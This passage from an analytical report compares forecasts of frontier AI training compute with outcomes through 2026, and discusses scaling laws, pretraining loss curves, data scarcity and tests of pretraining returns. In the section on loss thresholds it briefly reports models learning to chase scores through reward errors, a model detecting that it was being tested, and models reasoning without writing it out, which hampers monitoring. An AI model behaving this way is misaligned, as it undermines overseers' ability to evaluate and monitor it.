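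| Epoch AI, September 2025 | GPT-6 | More than GPT-4.5 | More than 6×10^25, or several times that | Expected run |
| Nesov, 2026 | 2026 | 1.3×10^27 (FP8) | 6.5×10^26 | Expected pretraining |
| Nesov, 2026 | 2027 | 6×10^27 (FP8) | 3×10^27 | Expected pretraining |
| Nesov, December 2026 | 2027, Anthropic's next model | 1.5×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 | Expected pretraining |

Dean's 2027 figure is the highest mainly because he assumes a year-long training run, while Nesov usually assumed three to four months. With the same chips and utilization, a 100-day run would give about 5×10^27 FLOP, the same as Nesov's first estimate for 2026.

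They also assumed different shares of a company's hardware for one run. Dean's training share was 36 to 40 percent. Nesov's 300 MW for a 2026 model was 15 to 30 percent of the 1 to 2 GW he thought a leading company had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's reported minimum for Astra was about 15 percent of the chips it had at that time, at the bottom of Nesov's range.

Epoch's median projection assumed that training compute would grow 4.6 times a year, but it was well below a trend line starting at GPT-4's release. To be on that line, the largest training run would need at least 3.6×10^27 FLOP by December 2026, about twice the top of Epoch's range. Epoch started from a lower level, so its forecast could be right even if the largest runs stayed below the line.

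### How accurate the forecasts were

This comparison uses the largest run with a published estimate, or the calculated figure for Astra where that is higher. The Anthropic figure is Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4. Nesov predicted in late 2024 that Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 would use 5×10^26 to 1×10^27 FLOP.

| Forecast | Forecast compute (FLOP) | Comparison | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
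| Dean, run ending May 2025 | 1×10^27 | Grok 4, 5×10^26 | 2 times |
| Nesov, Anthropic in mid to late 2025 | 5×10^26 to 1×10^27 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 | 3 to 7 times |
| Dean, run ending February 2026 | 4×10^27 | Grok 4, 5×10^26 | 8 times |
| Nesov (December 2024), 2026 | 5×10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, 9×10^26 | 6 times |
| Epoch AI (May 2025), end of 2026 | 1×10^27 to 2×10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, 9×10^26 | 1 to 2 times |

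Epoch's median projection scored best. All these scores could change if a company discloses a larger run, and Astra's true figure could easily be half or twice the one used here.

Epoch's prediction about GPT-6 was probably right too. The middle estimate for Astra is 14 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 and about three times Nesov's assumed figure of 3×10^26 for the same model. Astra would fall below Nesov's figure only if utilization were very low and the run were short. But the expected return to the trend hadn't happened by December 2026.

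#### Chips were available, but companies used them differently

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch later estimated about 16 million. He expected the leading company to average 1 million during 2025 and 4 million during 2026. Epoch's year-end figures for OpenAI fit those averages well.

Dean's mistake was in the part he had called a best guess. The run he forecast for February 2026 would have used about 650,000 H100-equivalents for eight months at 30 percent utilization. Astra reportedly used at least 250,000, and the estimate of 9×10^26 FLOP assumes 100 days at 40 percent utilization. Dean's run has 2.6 times as many chips and lasts about 2.4 times as long, but its lower utilization reduces the total difference to nearly fivefold. These differences could explain the gap, but they don't establish its cause because the length and utilization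 of Astra's run are assumptions.

Dean also assumed that OpenAI spent 40 percent of its 2024 compute on training runs and 4 percent on research experiments. Epoch's spending estimates suggest that final runs got much less than 40 percent. Dean's 40 percent may include runs that never led to a major release, but 4 percent still looks far too low for experiments.

Site delays explain more of the error in Nesov's December 2024 forecast. He thought Microsoft might be building a linked system of 500,000 to 700,000 Blackwell chips in 2025, but Fairwater Atlanta had about 150,000 at the end of that year. The first large Nvidia-based sites approached a gigawatt between June and November 2026, six to eleven months after he expected such systems. At growth of four to five times a year, a delay of that length would account for a factor of two to four, which could explain much of his sixfold overestimate.

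His prediction for Anthropic is a clearer case of one that failed because of how the chips were used. It was based on a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, and Amazon had about 460,000 running at New Carlisle by June 2025. Anthropic had the hardware in time, but it was also using those chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that it trained a model of the predicted size that year.

The forecasters also tended to assume that a leading company would need ever larger runs to stay ahead. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic thinks progress may speed up even without much larger runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms. If he is right, forecasters could not have predicted the size of the largest run from chip counts alone.

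### Predictions still open

The training run of 2×10^28 FLOP that Dean projected by March 2027 is now very unlikely. Completing it in 100 days at 40 percent utilization would take about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 90 percent of the chips OpenAI is projected to have at the end of 2026. A year-long run would have had to start in April 2026, and there is no public sign of a run that large.

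In the public forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative uses an easier target. It asks whether a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP will be released before 1 June 2027. The organizers will use the developer's own compute figure if there is one, and Epoch's estimate otherwise.

A model that size seems likely by then, since a 100-day run would need only about 30 percent of Abilene. A "yes" resolution is less certain, because it depends on when the model is released and whether someone publishes a figure. A "yes" wouldn't mean that the trend had returned, because the trend's lower edge will be more than six times the threshold by the deadline.

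Epoch's median range for the end of 2027 is harder to reach. Nesov's latest estimate for Anthropic's next model is less than a third of the range's lower end, though RL would add to that estimate. Another company could still reach the range by using most of Colossus 2 or by combining several sites.

### Forecasts of slower growth after 2027

Several forecasters expect the hardware available for training to grow much more slowly around the end of the decade. The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* bases this argument on cost. A leading training system cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024, and the essay estimates that Abilene's would cost $22 to $28 billion. At the same rate of increase, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

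According to the essay, the 2028 figure is barely plausible and the 2030 figure is out of reach unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, further speedups have to come from better chips, whose performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold speedup in training systems projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

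In the comments, one reader expected a milder slowdown, with chip production growing by a factor of 1.3 each year and hardware improving by a factor of 1.2. He also argued that chip designers' profit margins would shrink if investment slowed. The reply was that eliminating those margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly factories can expand.

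| Forecast | When growth slows | Growth afterwards, per year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2027 to 2029 | 1.4 times | Budgets stop growing |
| Reader's reply to it | About the same time | 1.6 times | Chip factories expand slowly |
| Dean | After 2027 | 1.7 times, for world chip output | Shortage of silicon wafers |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | After 2030 | About 1.6 times | Limits on power and chip manufacturing |

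The Dean and Epoch rates each come from multiplying separate assumptions. Dean expected annual growth in the number of chips to slow from a factor of 1.65 to 1.25 once AI had used up the spare capacity at chip factories, while chips kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year. Epoch's scenario assumes that investment grows only 20 percent a year after 2030.

*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* puts the slowdown in 2029 to 2031, when a leading company would have 5 GW for training at a cost of at least $50 billion a year. Nesov's 2026 estimates imply a more gradual change. He expects the training compute of the largest models to grow about 2.9 times a year, from about 1×10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2×10^29 in 2031.

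Epoch AI expects leading companies' growth to depend more on total chip production once they can't take a much larger share of the world's chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, so speeding up production further would be expensive.

Text could become scarce at about the same time. By the essay's calculation, a model that uses 1/32 of its parameters for each token would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens in a run of 4×10^27 FLOP. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but a run that size would have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times. Developers might use the compute for video or RL instead.

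Slower growth in hardware wouldn't immediately limit the largest training run, because companies could give it more of the chips they already have. If OpenAI raised the share of its chips used for its largest run from 15 to 60 percent, that run would quadruple in size without any new hardware. This would make up for about one year of growth at the lower end of the trend.

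## Gigawatt-scale runs as a test of returns to pretraining

People who argue about whether "scaling" still works are often arguing about different claims. The philosopher Toby Ord separates three:

- Loss falls predictably as pretraining compute rises.
- Companies keep increasing the compute they use for pretraining.
- Each tenfold increase in that compute brings benefits worth its cost.

Ord thinks loss may well keep falling as predicted. But he believes pretraining compute is growing more slowly than before GPT-4, and that each tenfold increase now brings smaller practical benefits.

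A developer could use a run on a whole gigawatt site to test whether loss still falls predictably, by comparing the result with a forecast from smaller runs. The run would add only one data point on the growth of compute. It would take longer to establish whether the run was worth the cost, because that depends on what the finished model can do and what else the company could have done with the chips.

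### What the scaling law predicts

The standard formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind study that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more data. In DeepMind's experiments, the exponents α and β were about 0.34 and 0.28.

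Pretraining compute is about 6 × N × D, so a company with ten times the compute can use √10, or about 3.16, times as many parameters and tokens. Each term then shrinks to about 70 percent of its earlier size:

parameters: 3.16^−0.34 ≈ 0.68

data: 3.16^−0.28 ≈ 0.72

The reducible part of the loss therefore falls by about 30 percent. The drop is almost the same with the best possible split between parameters and tokens, which makes the reducible part proportional to compute^−0.154.

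The formula already includes diminishing returns. At Grok 4's price of about $1 billion per 10^27 FLOP, going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP costs an extra $900 million and removes 30 percent of the reducible loss. Going to 10^28 costs another $9 billion and removes 30 percent of the remainder, or 21 percent of the original amount.

The change in total loss looks even smaller. With DeepMind's constants, a model trained with GPT-4's compute would have a loss of about 1.83, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.79.

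A two percent fall in loss could make a model much more useful or barely change it. If a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, that rises to 61 percent. But loss is an average over every token, and the improvement could come from tokens that have little effect on how useful the model is, such as the names in a news story.

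The formula doesn't include a model's capabilities, so it can't show which of these will happen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### GPT-4.5 as an earlier test

GPT-4.5 was the best-known attempt to improve a model mainly through larger pretraining, and many people took its disappointing results as evidence that the returns had run out.

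In November 2026, OpenAI published data that allows a fairer judgment. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 40 percent has a loss of about 0.92 on that token.

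The table lists these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures come from 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
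| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not published |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any earlier model in the table and scored ten points above GPT-4o. It looked weak next to o1 and o3, but OpenAI had trained those models to reason at length with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). The pretraining losses of o1 and o3 were almost the same as GPT-4o's. Critics were therefore comparing a gain from pretraining with a larger gain from RL, which doesn't show that the pretraining had failed.

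It would have been fairer to compare o3 with a version of GPT-4.5 that had the same RL. OpenAI never released such a version, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of time.

There is still some reason to think GPT-4.5's pretraining reduced loss less than the scaling law predicts. If it used three times GPT-4's compute, as Epoch estimates, the reducible loss should have fallen by about 16 percent. The actual fall of 0.034 matches that prediction only if GPT-4's reducible loss was about 0.21, which would put the irreducible loss on OpenAI's test data at about 0.7. But OpenAI expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.7, so the irreducible loss is probably lower and the predicted fall larger. If GPT-4.5 used more than three times GPT-4's compute, the shortfall is larger still.

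This check is rough, because DeepMind didn't fit its exponents to OpenAI's code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer can put more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for that, the published figures understate the progress after GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 was also a small test, since it used only three times GPT-4's compute. Even a whole-site run at Abilene that used only 16-bit arithmetic would have about 170 times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4.5's results are poor evidence of what such a run would achieve.

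### The drop in loss in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

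Two weeks after Pachocki, Kaplan published the same kind of data for Anthropic, again with unreleased models. The table lists the figures reported by 机器之心.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9 and 140.5 |
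| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shape of each curve is informative, and Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean its models are better.

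Anthropic's acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. The loss fell at about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the newest internal model. But Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, accounts for only about half of the later fall. An internal model appears on the chart months before a comparable release would, so mixing internal and released models makes recent progress look faster.

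Both curves are good evidence that pretraining hasn't stopped improving. They are much weaker evidence that larger runs caused the improvement.

### Why the curves don't isolate compute

Both companies plotted loss against time, but developers also found better training methods and collected better data over that time, in addition to using more compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but neither company has published the numbers needed to draw such a chart.

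The scaling law can't determine how much of the fall in loss from 0.876 to 0.761 came from extra compute, because that depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra used 9×10^26 FLOP, the middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra and about 14 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5. That increase would explain about half of the fall if the irreducible loss is 0.7, and all of it if the irreducible loss is about 0.5.

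The LessWrong user gw thinks publicly known events explain most of OpenAI's acceleration (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. It also had far more chips than its earlier runs used, so it could make several larger runs in quick succession.

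gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but it fits the slow years as well as the fast ones. If it is right, much of the drop was a one-time catch-up, and the rate of 0.156 a year won't last. OpenAI is more optimistic. According to overfeed.news, it thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Some of the drop could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about that explanation. The test set also consists of code, so adding more code to the training data would lower this loss without necessarily improving the model at anything else.

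#### Algorithmic progress

According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss, and he credits recent gains more to better algorithms than to larger runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 runs were small, which supports him, though the larger ones may have produced the models with the lowest losses.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure where the gains come from. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

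Most of what people call algorithmic progress may therefore be better data. But the experiment used about 350 million times less compute than a whole-site run at Abilene. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. They also think newer recipes are valuable mainly because they make large runs possible, since older methods tend to break down as models and clusters grow.

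MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that help more as compute increases. Methods that help equally at every scale account for less than a tenth of the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this scale dependence with invented numbers, in which splitting a model into experts might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

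If that is right, no single number can divide the credit between algorithms and compute, because some methods are worth little without a large run. Companies that stop enlarging their runs would also eventually get less from their research. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that existing estimates of algorithmic progress could change by almost a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions, so Kaplan's view is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

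### Whether lower loss makes a better model

Pachocki and Kaplan published their curves as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on loss thresholds and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before RL begins.

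Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three reservations about using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, yet their capability scores rose by more than ten points, about as much as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, even though o3 was more capable.

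He also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training ends, or train partly on a different objective, without harming the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies would give up almost nothing by doing this.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with very heavy RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL tasks, and a mistake in one task's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's tests of four models that went through post-training together, the larger ones behaved better. The misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

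If larger pretraining makes models easier to align, neither loss nor benchmarks would capture that benefit. Kaplan says the evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested. On the other hand, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

The first objection to limits on pretraining, that models also improve in other ways, applies to any test of its returns too. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, mostly post-training. The estimate may not hold for the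 leading closed models.

The strongest evidence that lower loss is worth paying for comes from OpenAI. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a large practical benefit, but the model probably also had far more RL than its predecessors, and OpenAI hasn't published results from the same RL on a weaker base model.

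### Whether there is enough text

A run on a gigawatt site would also need an enormous amount of data. DeepMind recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, so for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP:

3×10^27 = 6 × N × 20N

N = 5×10^12 parameters, and D = 20N = 1×10^14 tokens

That is 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need more data. If an eighth of the parameters are active and the best ratio is 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, as Nesov assumes, the run needs 170 to 245 trillion tokens. The upper figure is roughly the size of Common Crawl before filtering. A developer that kept a fifth of that text would have to train on it two to five times, which is about as much repetition as models tolerate.

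Commercial models often need much more text than that. Patel and Han write that frontier developers train on up to 100 times DeepMind's recommended number of tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At that extreme, 3×10^27 FLOP would train a 500-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trillion tokens, more than four times the text in Common Crawl. A company that wants a small, cheap model will therefore run short of text sooner than one that accepts a large model.

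The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much a data shortage would reduce the returns to extra compute. A company that can't get more data can use extra compute only to add parameters. Starting from the best balance of parameters and data, the first tenfold increase in compute would then cut the reducible loss by about 25 percent instead of 30, and the second by only about 15 percent. However large the model became, the total reduction could not exceed about 45 percent.

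This calculation ignores repeated data, although training on the same text again helps for a while. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied how to train models when the amount of text is fixed. They added two terms to DeepMind's formula. One is a penalty for overfitting, which grows when a large model sees the same text many times. The other is the gain from ensembling, or averaging the predictions of several models.

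In earlier studies with fixed data, extra compute eventually made models worse. Vegesna and colleagues found that the loss keeps falling if developers also increase weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages a model from memorizing its data. The settings their formula gave were still close to the best ones at 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, the formula prescribes nearly 7,000 times as many parameters as DeepMind's rule, or about 1.7 quadrillion spread over several models. This is a huge extrapolation, since some of the experiments used only 50 million tokens. Even if it holds, serving the models to customers would be very expensive. The result makes it more likely that loss will keep falling when text runs short, but it gives much less reason to think the extra compute is worth its cost.

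Developers can also generate synthetic text. Patel and Han didn't test how much this extends a dataset, but they consider the question crucial, because if synthetic data helps only a little, the main source of pretraining progress will run out.

### What a clean test would compare

A clean test of the returns to pretraining would train several models with the same methods, tokenizer and data mix, and vary only the compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* comes close, at a much smaller scale. The company used one recipe for four runs and measured the loss on new math problems in bits per byte, a unit that makes losses comparable across tokenizers.

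| Compute (FLOP) | Loss (bits per byte) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.890 | – |
| 10^22 | 0.770 | 0.120 |
| 10^23 | 0.647 | 0.123 |
| 10^24 | 0.587 | 0.060 |

Across the four runs, the third tenfold increase in compute helped half as much as the first. The standard scaling law predicts this decline, since if each gain is 70 percent of the one before, the third is 49 percent of the first. The individual steps fit the law less well, so four runs are too few to rule out a real change in returns.

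Magic's data also illustrate why comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of compute. Magic reports that, on a test it chose, its recipe reached the same loss with 15 times less compute than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 127 times less than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if recipes differ by only half that much, the difference can hide the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

At a gigawatt site, a developer could train models with 3×10^25, 3×10^26 and 3×10^27 FLOP. The two smaller runs would add about 11 percent to the cost of the largest, and companies already make smaller runs to plan large ones. The developer would publish its forecast for the largest run before that run finished, and measure loss on several kinds of text written after the training data was collected. It would then give the two larger models the same RL and compare their capabilities and serving costs.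 To judge whether the largest run was worth the money, it would also need a version of the 3×10^26 model that used the compute saved on pretraining for extra RL.

| Reducible loss after ten times the compute | Capability after RL | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by about 30% | Better than the smaller model with extra RL | Returns continue, and pretraining is the better use of the compute |
| Falls by about 30% | Better with the same RL, but no better than the smaller model with extra RL | Pretraining still works, but RL is at least as good a use of the compute |
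| Falls by about 30% | Hardly better than the smaller model with the same RL | Loss is still predictable but no longer useful |
| Falls much less, with plenty of new text | Hardly better | Returns to pretraining have declined |
| Falls much less, with heavily repeated text | Hardly better | Text has run short, which leaves the question about compute open |

Anthropic's next model, whose pretraining it has postponed to January, may be the first chance to try this. Nesov guesses that it will use at least 15 times as much compute as most of the company's 2026 models. If Anthropic also uses new methods, new data and more RL, the model's quality alone won't prove whether scaling worked. The clearest evidence against continued returns would be a fall in reducible loss of only around 10 percent for ten times the compute, with the recipe unchanged and enough new text. Under the standard scaling law,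 doubling the compute should achieve that much.
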